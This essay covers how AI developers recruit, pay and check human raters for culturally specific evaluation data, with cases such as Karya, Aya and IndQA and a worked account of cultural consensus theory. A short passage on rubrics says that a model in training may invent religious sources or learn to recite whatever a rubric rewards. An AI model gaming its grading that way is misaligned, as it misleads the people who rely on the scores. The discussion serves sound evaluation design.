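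Karya, an Indian organisation that gives rural people paid digital work, finds contributors through people who already know them. *ELR-1000* (Joshi, Gogoi and colleagues, 2025) describes how it collected 1,060 traditional recipes in ten languages of eastern India. Local charities helped Karya find one coordinator for each language, a native speaker living in the area, and the coordinators recruited 368 women and 26 men. Karya mainly sought women because they had learned the dishes over years of cooking for their families and household duties left them few other ways to earn money.

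A nationality filter would not have found these women, most of whom were new to digital work. But the coordinators looked for people aged 15 to 45 who had access to a smartphone and could read and write their language. The literacy requirement seems a missed opportunity, because Karya had designed its app for people who can't read, with icons and spoken instructions, and a grandmother who never learned to read may know dishes that her daughters no longer cook.

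The coordinators also reviewed every recipe, and project managers then checked samples across languages. A coordinator can tell within a minute whether a neighbour really speaks Mundari, which most platforms cannot do. But one person per language decides who takes part and whose work passes, and may favour friends and relatives.

Aya, the large volunteer project, let anyone join. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered and chose the languages they considered themselves proficient in. The sign-up form asked for country, age, gender and dialects. More than two-thirds of the volunteers were between 18 and 35, and 68 per cent were men. This makes the group a poor match for subjects such as proverbs or funeral customs, which older people often know more about.

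Small design choices affected who volunteered. At first, people could sign in only through Discord, a chat service that is blocked or little used in some countries, so the team later added Google accounts. Some of the 101 languages on the original list drew too few contributions from the open call to be included, while Wolof, which was not on the list, drew enough to be among the final 65.

Volunteers received points and a place on a public leaderboard instead of wages. They earned up to three points for correcting an existing example and two for writing a new one, which may have encouraged them to edit material from elsewhere instead of adding something from their own culture. Cohere, the company behind Aya, trained a language model on this and other data, and a separate group of paid evaluators judged the model. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that these evaluators also stated their own proficiency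 and that the company kept no formal record of their demographics.

### What do teams check, and what slips through?

Published studies often leave out details that readers need about the raters. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers reported how people were recruited for 90 per cent of the tasks, but gave their language proficiency for only 24 per cent and mentioned training for 19 per cent. Researchers may have checked more than they wrote down, and some probably assumed fluency in English. But papers gave less detail when they used people to evaluate models than when they used them to build datasets, even though the evaluations often support a paper's main claim.

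Hiring professionals doesn't guarantee careful work either. For *CultureSynth*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a professional service to find two native speakers of each of seven languages to check machine-written questions and answers about culture. In six of the languages, one rater approved all 120 questions as clear, while the other rejected between 2 and 15 per cent. The researchers attributed the largest gaps to different ideas of what makes a question self-contained. A rater who approves everything may also just be working quickly, and the approval rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

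Platforms also have to deal with fraud. Workers can hide their location, use someone else's account or have a chatbot do the rating. For *AI Is a Lot of Work*, Dzieza (2023) interviewed a Kenyan worker who ran accounts in several countries and worked wherever the pay was best. The worker used ChatGPT to finish tasks quickly, including one that involved rating another chatbot's answers, and reported getting high marks for quality.

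Larger studies suggest that this worker was not a rare exception. Kennedy and colleagues (2020), in *The Shape of and Solutions to the MTurk Quality Crisis*, examined 38 studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and found that people increasingly used remote servers to get into studies meant for other countries. These people gave particularly poor answers. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on the same site to summarise research abstracts, and estimated that 33 to 46 per cent used a language model. Only 44 workers took part, and people are more tempted to hand over writing a summary than choosing the better of two answers, but chatbots have become far better and more common since then.

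Paying by country gives people a reason to lie about where they live. On the platform that Ayad and colleagues used to find raters in twelve countries, the standard rate was $5 an hour in India and $15 in Germany. An Indian worker who passed as German would triple their pay, and their ratings would be recorded as German opinion. A false location matters much more here than in ordinary rating work, because location is the main evidence that the rater knows the culture.

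Raters who secretly use AI can also make an LLM judge look more accurate than it is. If their labels come from a model similar to the judge, the two may agree because they make the same mistakes, and a team might take that agreement as proof that the judge understands the culture.

Attention checks do little against any of this. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), which had crowd workers judge summaries, made 5 to 10 per cent of each task hidden questions with known answers and rejected anyone who failed them. That catches people who click at random, but a chatbot or an attentive person from the wrong country would pass easily.

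A short video call in the language, with a few questions about local life, is harder to fake. Teams can also mix answers with planted errors into the ordinary work throughout a project, since a qualified person may pass the entry test and then let someone else use the account. But strict identity checks will turn away honest people who have no passport or who share a phone with their family, and many of them live in the communities developers find hardest to reach.

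### What do raters earn?

Pay depends heavily on where raters live and what kind of work the team thinks it is paying for. For *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), a staffing agency supplied eight part-time raters, who worked 17 hours a week for ten weeks. The table lists their pay alongside the other published figures.

| Source and year | Raters | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| *Annotator in the Loop*, 2024 | Part-time staff from an agency | $15 an hour, later $18 for one group, plus bonuses |
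| *Aya Model*, 2024 | Evaluators who stated their own fluency | 30 Canadian dollars an hour |
| *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, 2025 | Members of eight national cultures | $20 an hour |
| *CultureSynth*, 2025 | Native speakers from a professional service | About $0.57 to $1.71 per question and answer |
| Joshi and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly rural women in eastern India | $8.68 per recipe |
| *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, 2025 | Three postgraduates in language technology | $30 an hour, plus bonuses |
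| Ayad and colleagues, 2026 | Lay raters in India, Pakistan and the Philippines | $5 to $6 an hour |
| Ayad and colleagues, 2026 | Lay raters in Nigeria, Egypt and Uganda | $7 an hour |
| Ayad and colleagues, 2026 | Lay raters in six richer countries | $10 (UK) to $15 (Germany and Canada) an hour |

Prices per item are hard to compare with hourly wages. If a CultureSynth item took three minutes, its price would equal $11 to $34 an hour, but at ten minutes it would equal only $3 to $10. The service that supplied the raters presumably kept part of the money too. Ayad and colleagues paid a total of $3,022.50 for 1,860 labels, or $1.63 a label. That total matches the hourly rates exactly if the platform allowed ten minutes for each scene.

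Marketplaces quote much higher figures for specialists. Dzieza reported in 2023 that some specialist work paid $50 an hour or more. In October 2025 Mercor, a large expert marketplace, said people on its platform earned more than $85 an hour on average. That figure is Mercor's own, and it averages over fields as different as software, medicine and law. It doesn't show what a specialist in a small language would be offered, or how many hours of work they would get.

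Even these rates would add little to a large developer's costs. The inheritance law experiment proposed earlier would take 150 hours of expert rating, which would cost about $12,750 at $85 an hour, compared with $3,000 at the $20 paid on Prolific. A university group in Kampala might find the difference prohibitive, but a large developer would probably have more trouble finding the right people than paying them.

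### Does cultural knowledge earn an expert's rate?

On this evidence, cultural knowledge without a credential rarely earns expert pay. The three postgraduates paid $30 an hour counted as experts because they were studying language technology. The women who recorded recipes for Karya earned a fixed price per piece, although they had decades of practice among them and in some cases were documenting knowledge that few others have.

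Each recipe was a substantial piece of work, with an average of about 27 sound recordings, 11 photographs and 200 words of text. Joshi and colleagues don't report how long a recipe took, but if it took two hours, the pay was $4.34 an hour. Living costs in rural Jharkhand are far lower than in the countries where most AI researchers work, so this wage isn't directly comparable with wages there. Perrigo reported in *Time* in 2023 that Karya's minimum was about $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage.

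Fixed prices also caused trouble because some dishes took hours and used old techniques, while others were simple but just as authentic. One price for both seemed unfair to the women who did more work, but paying less for a simple dish would have implied that it mattered less. Karya kept the single price and required a minimum number of steps. A team that pays scholars per answer will have the same problem, because one inheritance case may take two minutes and the next an hour of consulting books.

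Crowd platforms tend to ignore raters' knowledge. Ayad and colleagues paid each person the standard rate for their country, so a retired Ugandan judge would presumably have earned the same $7 an hour as a student. Many religious scholars would do no better on a marketplace where raters upload degrees to show expertise, since someone who has studied for years under a respected teacher may not have a degree.

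A test could replace the degree requirement. Anyone who finds most of the errors planted in a sample of answers would earn the expert rate, however they learned the subject. Someone qualified would have to write the test first, and the team should pay applicants for their time, even if they fail. The test would still be worth the expense, because it would let in good raters who lack the degree and screen out people whose degree is real but covers the wrong subject.

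### Does better pay improve the ratings?

Whether extra pay improves raters' work depends on whether they could do better by trying harder. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, randomly varied the pay for sorting images and solving word puzzles on Mechanical Turk. People who were paid more did more tasks, but their work was no more accurate. Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tested bonuses for accuracy. The bonuses helped with tasks such as proofreading, where people find more mistakes if they try harder, but did little for tasks where effort made no difference.

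For a general rater, judging the grandfather question is mostly the second kind of work. A bonus can't make someone remember a rule they never learned, though a large one might lead them to look it up or ask a chatbot. An expert already knows the rule, so a bonus could pay for a slower, more careful reading.

Recent projects on AI data don't settle whether higher pay improves ratings. In *Annotator in the Loop*, one of two groups got a raise from $15 to $18 an hour after it had worked quickly and agreed well, so the raise didn't cause the good work. In the study by Ayad and colleagues, raters in the six countries with the lowest pay agreed with one another more than those in the other six, with an average weighted kappa of 0.37 compared with 0.22. This doesn't mean that low pay helps, because each country's raters saw different scenes and $7 buys much more in Uganda than $15 does in Germany.

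Pay probably matters most because it affects who accepts the work. Rashid and colleagues expect that recruiting more senior professionals will affect how much they have to pay. If a project offers $7 an hour, a practising lawyer will ignore the offer and a law student may accept it, and the student's ratings will differ from those the lawyer would have given, even with equal effort. No experiment seems to have tested this with cultural experts. A team could do so cheaply by advertising the same work at two rates, chosen at random for each mosque, faculty or professional body, and giving every applicant the same test.

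### Consent, credit, ownership and refusal

Some people have concerns that pay alone doesn't resolve, such as what a company will do with their knowledge, whether it will name them, who will own the result, and whether they can refuse part of the work. In Karya's project, some communities were wary of sharing traditional knowledge at all. The coordinators explained the purpose in familiar terms, participants gave informed consent before they began, and Karya was open about payment and how their contributions would be used later.

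Credit is the easiest of these to offer. Rashid and colleagues list their contributors by name as "data authors" and gave some of them certificates. Credit can be worth more than a small fee to a lecturer who needs publications, and it may be the only option where paying is difficult. In Brazil, legal requirements may prevent the project from paying experts directly, so the team is considering authorship and a recognised certificate in AI instead. But naming people can put them at risk. Some participants in Uganda feared repercussions if they wrote questions about sexual orientation, and being listed as authors could increase that fear.

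Those participants needed a way to skip a subject without losing pay or standing. A right of refusal also improves the data, because people who must answer everything will guess or give the safe answer. A scholar should be able to record that neither of two answers about inheritance is fit to give a family, or that the question belongs before a court. Withdrawing a rating later is harder, because deleting it from a team's files does not remove its effect on a model already trained on it.

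Ownership raises the largest questions. Marivate names four frameworks that let communities keep control of their language data:

- The CARE Principles come from an international network for Indigenous data rights. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They are general principles, so each project has to turn them into actual terms.
- *Kaitiakitanga* is a Māori word for guardianship. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, used the idea for a licence under which it looks after recordings on behalf of the people they came from. Outsiders have to ask permission, and their use should benefit Māori.
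- The Esethu Framework began with a collection of isiXhosa speech in South Africa. Its licence is meant to bring in income that pays for more data in African languages.
- The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) gives users in Africa and other developing regions easier terms than users in rich countries, who are expected to share benefits in return.

The Aya project, by contrast, released its volunteers' work under a standard open licence, so anyone, including companies, can use it for free. This helps small research groups that could never pay for such data, and many volunteers no doubt wanted it. But a rich company can also build a product on the work and owe the volunteers nothing. Karya released its recipes under its own licence and, according to Perrigo, passes money from reselling data back to the workers who produced it.

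All these licences suit recordings and texts better than ratings. A recipe can be traced to a community, but a preference record only marks which of two machine-written answers a rater chose. A single mark is worth almost nothing, and it is hard to say what a community would own. A community's claim is stronger when an expert also explains why an answer fails, because the explanation may contain knowledge that took years to acquire. A team could pay for the marks and agree separate terms for the explanations.

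Marivate warns that the time needed to agree such terms limits how fast a project can grow. Karya began with about 30 women in three villages where it already had contacts, then expanded to ten languages. A developer who wants 3,000 ratings by the end of the month can't build up this slowly and will probably use a crowd platform with a nationality filter.

The counterargument is that good terms bring in people whom money alone would not. Te Hiku Media is the best example. Hao (2022), in *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People*, reported that about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of Māori speech for Te Hiku in ten days. Te Hiku had refused to help when an American data company offered to pay Māori speakers for recordings. The community distrusted that outside offer but was willing to record for an organisation it knew.

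This doesn't prove that the licence persuaded people to take part. Te Hiku had been broadcasting to these listeners for decades, and it ran the campaign as a competition. Reading sentences aloud is also much easier than judging answers about religious law. A newcomer who copied the licence without having that history with the community might recruit nobody. That suggests working through an organisation the community already trusts, such as a broadcaster, a seminary or a women's group, and letting it negotiate the terms. The developer would have to find out whom that organisation represents and whom it leaves out.

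## How many qualified raters are enough?

A seminary or a broadcaster might introduce a developer to a dozen qualified people, each with a few hours to spare. If all twelve judge every answer, they will get through very few, but if only one person judges each answer, nobody will notice that person's mistakes.

The number depends on what the ratings are for. Ranking whole systems by popularity takes many raters. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which compares computer voices in Indian languages, found that rankings became stable with about 200 raters for five systems and about 100 for seven.

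Estimating an average score on a scale takes fewer. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting ratings of words, finds 10 to 20 people usually enough. It relies on the Spearman-Brown formula. If two raters' scores typically have a correlation of $r$, the average of $k$ raters' scores has a reliability of

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Reliability here means how closely a group's average rating would match the average from another group of the same size. If the ratings of any two raters have a correlation of only 0.2, it takes 16 raters to reach a reliability of 0.8.

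Even fewer raters can be enough to settle a question that has a right answer, such as whether a school of law accepts a ruling, if they know the subject. Researchers can calculate how many are needed with cultural consensus theory, which Pothugunta and Lalor used to compare language models with people.

### Finding the answers without an answer key

An anthropologist who asks villagers about medicinal plants often doesn't know the right answers or which villagers know them. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, set out the theory as a way to estimate both from the same interviews. It relies on the idea that people who know a subject will give the same answers, while people who guess will agree only by chance. It makes three assumptions:

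- Each question has one correct answer within the culture, and it is the same for everyone interviewed.
- The informants answer independently of one another.
- Each informant has the same chance of knowing the answer to every question, so the questions should cover one subject and be about equally hard.

"Correct" means correct within the culture. The method can recover what a town believes about a disease even if doctors would disagree.

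An informant's competence, $D$, is the probability of knowing the answer instead of guessing. With $L$ options to choose from, the chance of a correct answer is

$$D + \frac{1-D}{L}$$

A rater with a competence of 0.7 choosing between two options knows the answer 70 per cent of the time and guesses correctly another 15 per cent, and is therefore right 85 per cent of the time.

Two informants give the same answer if both know it, if one knows it and the other guesses it, or if both make the same guess. Adding up these cases gives the probability that informants $i$ and $j$ match:

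$$D_iD_j + \frac{1-D_iD_j}{L}$$

This formula doesn't involve the correct answers, so anyone can count how often two people match and work backwards to the product of their competences. With two options, the product is twice the share of matches, minus one. Two informants give one equation with two unknowns, which has no single solution. Three informants give three equations, enough to find each person's competence. If $P_{12}$ is the product for informants 1 and 2, then

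$$D_1 = \sqrt{\frac{P_{12}\,P_{13}}{P_{23}}}$$

Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. One student matched two others on 27 and 25 questions, and those two matched each other on 34. The products are therefore 0.35, 0.25 and 0.70, which give the first student an estimated competence of 0.35, the same as the figure from the student's real score. The estimates for the other two are 0.99 and 0.71, although both are 0.80 based on their real scores. Chance has a large effect with only 40 questions, and adding a fourth student changed these two estimates to 0.90 and 0.76. Across all 41 students, the competences estimated from matches had a correlation of 0.93 with those from the real scores.

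The method then works out the answers by a weighted vote. When a question has two options, the vote of a person with competence $D$ has a weight of $\ln\frac{1+D}{1-D}$, which is 2.94 for a competence of 0.9 and 1.10 for 0.5. One person with a competence of 0.9 can therefore outvote two people at 0.5 but not three. With only four students, two of whom knew little, the weighted vote got 37 of the 40 answers right.

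### From competence to a number of raters

Suppose all the informants have a competence of 0.7, so that each is right 85 per cent of the time. Each vote for an answer multiplies the odds that it is correct by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each vote against it divides the odds by the same factor, so only the size of the lead matters. A lead of two votes gives 97 per cent confidence, and a lead of three gives 99.5 per cent.

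With nine informants, the correct answer leads by at least three votes when six or more people choose it. The probability of this is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.85^k\,0.15^{9-k} \approx 0.966$$

Seven informants would settle about 93 per cent of questions at this level of confidence. Eight would settle fewer, because an even number of voters can't produce a lead of exactly three. Nine is therefore the smallest number that settles at least 95 per cent. Nearly all the remaining questions end in a five-to-four split, which the team can recognise as unsettled. A wrong answer would lead by three or more votes on fewer than one question in 1,000.

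The table repeats the calculation for other levels of competence.

| Competence | Chance of a right answer | Expected kappa between two raters | Lead needed for 99% confidence | Raters needed to settle 95% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.25 | 5 votes | 23 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.36 | 4 votes | 14 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 0.49 | 3 votes | 9 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.64 | 3 votes | 7 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.81 | 2 votes | 4 |

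Raising raters' competence from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the number needed by more than half, so a developer may do better to spend money on testing applicants than on hiring more raters.

A team can use the kappa column to estimate competence from a small pilot. When both options are equally common, the kappa between two equally competent raters is the square of their competence. The two specialists in Islamic law who graded answers for Elmahjub and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.73, which suggests a competence of about 0.85 and a panel of four. The HealthBench physicians' kappa of about 0.36 suggests a panel of 14. These estimates are rough because the specialists had reference solutions and the physicians' verdicts were mostly "met". The conversion also assumes that raters agree because they know the answer.

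### When a community has no shared answer

Weller interviewed people in a Guatemalan town of 21,000 about 27 diseases. Informants classified each disease as contagious or non-contagious, and by whether it needed a "hot" or "cold" remedy. Many writers had assumed that people in Latin America shared this hot-cold distinction, which comes from traditional medicine.

The informants clearly shared beliefs about contagion. All 24 classified arthritis and diabetes as non-contagious and measles as contagious, and their average competence was 0.82. But they did not agree about remedies. Of the 23 people who did the remedy task, 11 thought diabetes needed a cold remedy and 12 thought it didn't.

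A close vote on one disease could be due to chance, so Romney and colleagues looked at the whole pattern of agreement. If everyone draws on the same set of answers, differences in competence should explain most of who agrees with whom. Researchers can check this with factor analysis, a statistical method that splits the pattern into components. By the usual rule, the largest component should be at least three times as large as the next, and no informant should have a negative competence.

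For contagion, the largest component explained 69 per cent of the variation and the next explained 8 per cent. For remedies, the figures were 23 and 20 per cent, and 11 informants had negative values. To check whether the town held two separate traditions about remedies, the researchers analysed the other 12 informants alone, but those 12 didn't share a set of answers either.

Interviewing more people would have shown how the town's opinion on diabetes remedies divides, but not which remedy is right. If 55 per cent of the town favoured a hot remedy, a thousand informants would probably be enough to establish that majority, and a reward model fitted to their choices would score the hot remedy about 0.20 higher. A good answer to a question about local remedies would report the division instead of picking the more popular side.

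### Applying the theory to model answers

A pair of model answers can serve as a two-option question if the form asks which answer the tradition accepts rather than which one the rater likes. Every rater has to judge the same pairs, and the pairs should all concern one subject. Pothugunta and Lalor note that language technology researchers have rarely used this method. Its value for preference data is therefore mostly untested.

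Projects can accidentally undermine their raters' independence. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) sensibly told its raters not to discuss their scores until they had finished. But it also told them to give the lower score when unsure between two, which makes uncertain raters agree because of the instruction rather than their knowledge.

Suppose raters mark answers "good" or "bad", half the answers are good, and each rater knows the right mark half the time. If they guess when unsure, two raters match on 62.5 per cent of answers. If they always mark "bad" when unsure, they match on 75 per cent, and the formula estimates their competence at 0.71 instead of 0.5. Romney and colleagues describe a version of the formula that avoids this problem by using covariance, a measure of how far two people's answers vary together.

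The estimates are distorted more when raters are drawn to the same wrong answers. In the inheritance example, the nine general raters choose the fluent answer 70 per cent of the time, and the expert always chooses the correct one. If the fluent answer is wrong in every pair, any two general raters agree 58 per cent of the time, so each appears to have a competence of 0.4. Each agrees with the expert only 30 per cent of the time. The method would treat the fluent answers as correct and give the expert a competence of −1.

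A team that sees a negative competence score should suspect that something is wrong. But if the fluent answer were right in half the pairs, the expert would score zero and look like someone guessing, so the team would get no warning. A team therefore can't rely on cultural consensus theory to find a few experts in a crowd that shares a bias. It should first test its raters with planted errors, then use the theory to decide how many of those who passed should judge each answer.

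### When qualified raters agree on the wrong answer

Even a good panel can share a mistake. One true-or-false statement in the students' test was that an actor named Burton had starred in *Spartacus*. The star was Kirk Douglas, but most of the students marked the statement true, and the method gave the same answer. Adding more students from the same university would only have increased the estimated confidence in that wrong answer.

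Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, used mathematics and simulations to work out when agreement is good evidence. If people judge independently and have no common bias, answers that attract more agreement are much more likely to be right. Agreement is weaker evidence of each person's competence. When everyone is about equally competent, someone in the minority was probably just unlucky, so a team shouldn't dismiss a rater over a few dissenting votes.

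Independent raters are hardest to find in small communities, where the experts may all have studied with the same teacher. Suppose nine jurists inherited their teacher's mistakes on one question in 20. They will agree almost unanimously on the wrong answer to those questions, so their collective accuracy can't rise much above 95 per cent, however many fellow students join them. Adding an expert who trained elsewhere would help more than adding a tenth student of the same teacher. Mistakes are harder to define for local customs, because an error that a teacher passed on to everyone may have become the custom.

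Rival schools of law violate the assumption that all raters share one set of correct answers, and the three-to-one rule may not detect this. Suppose five Hanafi and four Maliki jurists, who all know their own schools perfectly, judge many pairs of answers. In 5 per cent of the pairs, one answer follows the Hanafi rule and the other the Maliki rule. Jurists from different schools still agree on the other 95 per cent, so the panel easily passes the three-to-one rule. The method would estimate every jurist's competence at above 0.95. On the disputed pairs, it would then give the Hanafi answer a probability of more than 99 per cent of being correct, because the panel has one more Hanafi than Maliki jurist.

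Naming the school in each prompt would solve this, provided the raters know that school's law. When nobody knows in advance what the groups are, a team could use later versions of the theory, such as the models in Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), which can detect groups with different sets of correct answers. These models would need enough disputed questions and enough raters from each group. If a minority school had only one rater on the panel, that rater would probably still look erratic.

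The theory does not cover matters of taste. Romney and colleagues say that "preference" data, where each person may have their own view, need a different kind of model. If nine experts in Urdu poetry split six to three on which of two correct ghazals is more moving, the three have not made an error.

### Does the method measure knowledge?

Aunger (1999), in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, tested the method on interviews in which 450 people in the Ituri Forest, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said which foods they avoided. When Aunger repeated the analysis on different parts of the data, for example by leaving out the youngest people or changing the set of questions, the supposedly shared beliefs changed considerably. Random samples from one ethnic group differed almost as much as samples from different groups.

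A person's competence score also depended on whom the method grouped them with. The people it rated highly were not those with more schooling or a recognised role as keepers of tradition. A developer might expect a method that finds cultural experts to include at least some of those people, although communities can give such roles for reasons other than knowledge.

Aunger also notes that people can agree without sharing a tradition. Boster and Weller asked Americans, who have no traditional system of hot and cold foods, to classify foods as hot or cold. The Americans agreed with one another as much as people in a culture with such a system, apparently because they went by spiciness and serving temperature. General raters may similarly agree because they all judge answers by their fluency.

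The Ituri test was harsher than normal use of the method. Aunger acknowledges breaking some of its unwritten rules, for example by recoding answers in several ways. A developer can still apply the idea with little effort by repeating the analysis with half the raters, or without the oldest or youngest, and distrusting any answer that changes.

Another problem is that equally competent people can get different competence scores. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) reports Weller's finding that the method produces such differences, and that they are sometimes large. Chance easily explains this. If 20 people with a competence of 0.7 answer 40 two-option questions, they will average 34 right answers, but individual scores will typically run from about 30 to 38. After correction for guessing, scores of 30 and 38 give competence estimates of 0.5 and 0.9.

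A developer who used such scores to pay bonuses or drop raters would mostly be rewarding luck. The 2013 paper provides a statistical test of whether a group's scores vary more than they would by chance, and a team should run a similar test before treating its raters differently.

### Which agreement coefficient to report

Most projects report an agreement coefficient instead of using consensus theory. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains which coefficient suits which task. Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of ratings for every item, while Krippendorff's alpha allows for missing ratings. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is suited to numerical scores and measures how much of their variation comes from real differences between the items.

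When nearly all the labels are the same, kappa can be low even if raters agree closely, as happened with the judges tested in 25 languages. In a check of their scenarios, Borah and colleagues found that raters agreed 96.3 per cent of the time, and reported a value of 0.96 for Gwet's AC1, a coefficient designed for lopsided labels. If each rater had approved 98 per cent of the items, chance agreement would have been about 96 per cent and kappa only 0.06. AC1 would then be high because the raters seldom disagreed, but the low kappa would mean that the data contained almost no evidence that they could recognise a bad item.

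When raters compare two answers, a team can avoid most of this trouble by showing the answers in random order. The correct answer is then on each side about half the time, and these coefficients are nearly the same as long as raters don't favour one side of the screen.

Whichever coefficient a team reports, James recommends publishing a confidence interval with it to show how precise it is.

### What two or three raters per country can establish

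Many projects use two or three people per country or language. Zhang and colleagues used two native speakers per language for CultureSynth, and Sahu and colleagues used three people per prompt to check their culture labels. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), a study of computer speech, calls three the practical minimum for a stable estimate of Krippendorff's alpha. Three may be enough to measure agreement, but not necessarily to settle individual answers.

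Suppose again that each rater has a competence of 0.7 and chooses between two answers. Two raters agree about three-quarters of the time, and when they do, they are right 97 per cent of the time. On the remaining quarter, their votes cancel out. Three raters are unanimous on 62 per cent of pairs and right on 99.5 per cent of those. When they split two to one, the majority is right 85 per cent of the time, which is no better than asking one person. Overall, the majority of three is right on 94 per cent of pairs. That may be good enough for training data, but it is weak support for a benchmark's answer key, where about one label in 16 would be wrong.

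Small panels also make it hard to tell how competent each rater is. If two raters agree on 74.5 per cent of pairs, both may have a competence of 0.7, or one may have 0.98 and the other 0.5. Three raters are enough to estimate each person's competence, but they leave no spare equation for checking whether the raters share one set of answers. Four raters provide six equations for four unknowns, so four is the smallest panel that allows any such check. A real test of whether a country shares a belief needs many more raters.

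Three people also cannot represent a country's range of opinion. If a third of the population holds a different view from the rest, there is about a 30 per cent chance that none of three randomly chosen raters will hold it. Developers rarely choose raters at random, so the real risk is probably higher.

Sometimes a clearer question would help more than another rater. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* collected three ratings for each of 9,738 pairs of prompts and answers, from raters in five Arab regions, and reports a weighted kappa of 0.54. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three such ratings would have a reliability of roughly 0.78, which seems adequate. But the raters' written reasons showed that their sharpest disagreements were mostly about which standard to apply. Some thought an appropriate answer should openly take an Arab-Islamic position, while others wanted a balanced account.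 Averaging a 1 and a 5 gives a 3, a score that neither rater would defend. The developer has to decide which standard applies, and could then ask the same three people again.

*FanarGuard* (2025), a safety filter for Arabic language models, also used three raters, with an ICC of 0.64. An inspection of their disagreements found that they came mainly from debatable subjects, invented content in the answers and discomfort with sensitive facts, with only a few apparent labelling mistakes. More raters would help with the mistakes but would not make the subjects less debatable.

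The number of raters needed also depends on the material being judged. In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025), ten linguists who are native speakers of Kanuri, a language of the Lake Chad region, scored how natural machine-written sentences sounded. For sentences from two Claude models, the average of five or six linguists' scores reached moderate reliability (an ICC of 0.5). For sentences from two OpenAI models, even the average of all ten linguists' scores did not reach that level. The linguists may have applied different standards to those sentences, or the sentences may have differed little in quality, which also lowers the ICC.

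Larger panels are possible even for languages with few trained linguists. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) describes a plan for about five to ten volunteer native speakers to rate each translation into Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two closely related varieties spoken in Namibia. Each session will include five to ten translations known to be good or bad, so that the team can filter out raters who misjudge them. Fluent speakers can do this work because it mostly requires knowing the language. Finding nine people who can judge a disputed inheritance in either variety would be much harder.

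## How can a few hours of expert time cover more answers?

If nine experts each spent five minutes on every answer, 200 hours of their combined time would cover only 266 answers. Developers have four main ways to get more from those hours. Experts can write rubrics for a language model to apply, or check examples a model has drafted. They can also leave ordinary comparisons to general raters and judge only those that require their knowledge, or concentrate on the most informative questions.

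### Experts write the rubric and a model applies it

An expert writes a rubric once, setting out what a good answer to a question needs, and a model then uses it to mark any number of answers. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a large test built this way with 261 Indian experts, among them a Telugu screenwriter, a Kannada dictionary editor and a historian of Bengal. The test has 2,278 questions, about nine per expert, in 12 languages and ten subject areas such as food, law and religion.

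For each question, an expert also wrote an ideal answer and a list of items an answer should include or avoid, with more points for the more important items. Other experts reviewed the material and asked for fixes before it was final. A model checks an answer against each item on the list, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available.

An expert's rubric for the question about the grandfather and two brothers might give four points for saying that the schools of law disagree, three for matching each rule to its school, two for the correct shares, and one for advising the family to find out which law applies to them. The fluent answer that gives the grandfather everything would get few points, if any. The clumsy but better answer would get five out of ten, because it mentions the disagreement and includes the advice but names no schools and states no shares. Like a judge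 given a reference answer, the marking model needs little knowledge of inheritance law to score answers this way.

OpenAI also tried to avoid using the experts' time on easy questions. It tested each question on its strongest models at the time (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) and kept only those that most of these models failed. This "adversarial filtering" leaves room for later models to improve, but it makes scores harder to compare. OpenAI warns that the filter may put its own models at a disadvantage against other companies'. The questions also differ between languages, so a higher score in Tamil than in Odia doesn't mean a model knows Tamil better.

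At the launch in November 2025, according to the Indian exam-preparation site Adda247, GPT-5 scored 34.9 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 34.3 per cent and GPT-4o 20.3 per cent. Given the filter, GPT-5's tiny lead over Gemini means little. Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores are a poor guide to current models.

Rubrics typically fail on errors that their writers didn't foresee. Some models have supported their inheritance answers with invented sayings of the Prophet, and an answer that did this could still earn all ten points on the grandfather question. The expert can add a criterion against invented sources, but a model in training will produce thousands of answers and some will go wrong in new ways. Training also rewards a model for whatever the rubric lists, so it may learn to recite the names of four schools in every answer about family law.

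Rubrics also depend on the model that applies them, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't report how often that model agrees with the experts. In Think-as-Locals, a reward model writes its own criteria, so experts don't have to write them, but they still have to judge answers.

### Experts check what a model has drafted

Writing examples from scratch is slow, so some teams have a model draft them and ask people to check the drafts. Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026) built the ArabPref dataset this way in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*. It covers 200 aspects of behaviour, such as greetings, dress and alcohol, in the 22 countries of the Arab League. The researchers gathered descriptions of local customs from travel blogs, embassy advice and an existing database. Gemini 2.5 Flash then turned these into pairs of one preferred and one discouraged behaviour.

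Forty reviewers, two or three per country, checked the pairs that the researchers had set aside for testing. Almost all lived in the country they were judging. They came through a professional language service and had to know local norms, though their knowledge of law or religion had not necessarily been tested. They rejected 594 of the 3,894 English pairs (15.25 per cent).

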